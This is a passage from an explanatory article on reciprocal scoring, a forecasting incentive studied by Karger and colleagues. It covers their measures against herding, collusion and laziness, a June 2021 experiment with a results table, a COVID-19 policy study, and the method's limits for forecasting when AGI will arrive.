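At 100%, the forecasters ignore their private evidence and repeat the published figure. This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts because Metaculus's medians are public and widely quoted.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find, to discourage people from holding back information that the other group might lack. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. They would also require visible contributions to team discussions and have judges assess people's reasoning, to discourage laziness. To prevent collusion, they suggest keeping the teams anonymous and having more than two.

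A forecaster might also expect the other group to be biased and copy that bias. The proposed solution is to recruit people known to be well calibrated, so that nobody expects a bias. This works less well for AGI, because recruits would have shown their calibration only on short-term questions, and even superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

The main experiment, in June 2021, had 1,284 online participants. They forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly told some that prizes would go to the best Brier scores, some that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that winners would be drawn by lot. Errors are relative to the lottery group's average, so lower is better:

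| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly on central forecasts. It did slightly worse when people had to give a whole range (p = 0.03), as they would when forecasting an AGI date. Both methods clearly did better than the lottery group.

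This is good evidence that predicting experts makes people work harder, but a weaker test of the full method. The participants were predicting a separate panel, and the superforecasters on it were competing for prizes based on real outcomes less than four weeks away. For a question about AGI in 2050, nobody could reward the panel for being right that soon. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) similarly classes the experiment as closer to another technique, in which people are scored against a trusted stand-in for the truth, and asks whether the results would hold in other settings.

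In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' ranking of the policies holds up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so agreement between the teams can't show that their estimates were accurate.

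Reciprocal scoring would be more useful for AGI if organisers collected forecasts before participants could see a community median, though most people who follow the subject already know roughly what Metaculus shows. It would also help to ask participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of the other group's. An analyst could then compare the two to see how far the prize had moved each participant's answer towards the consensus.
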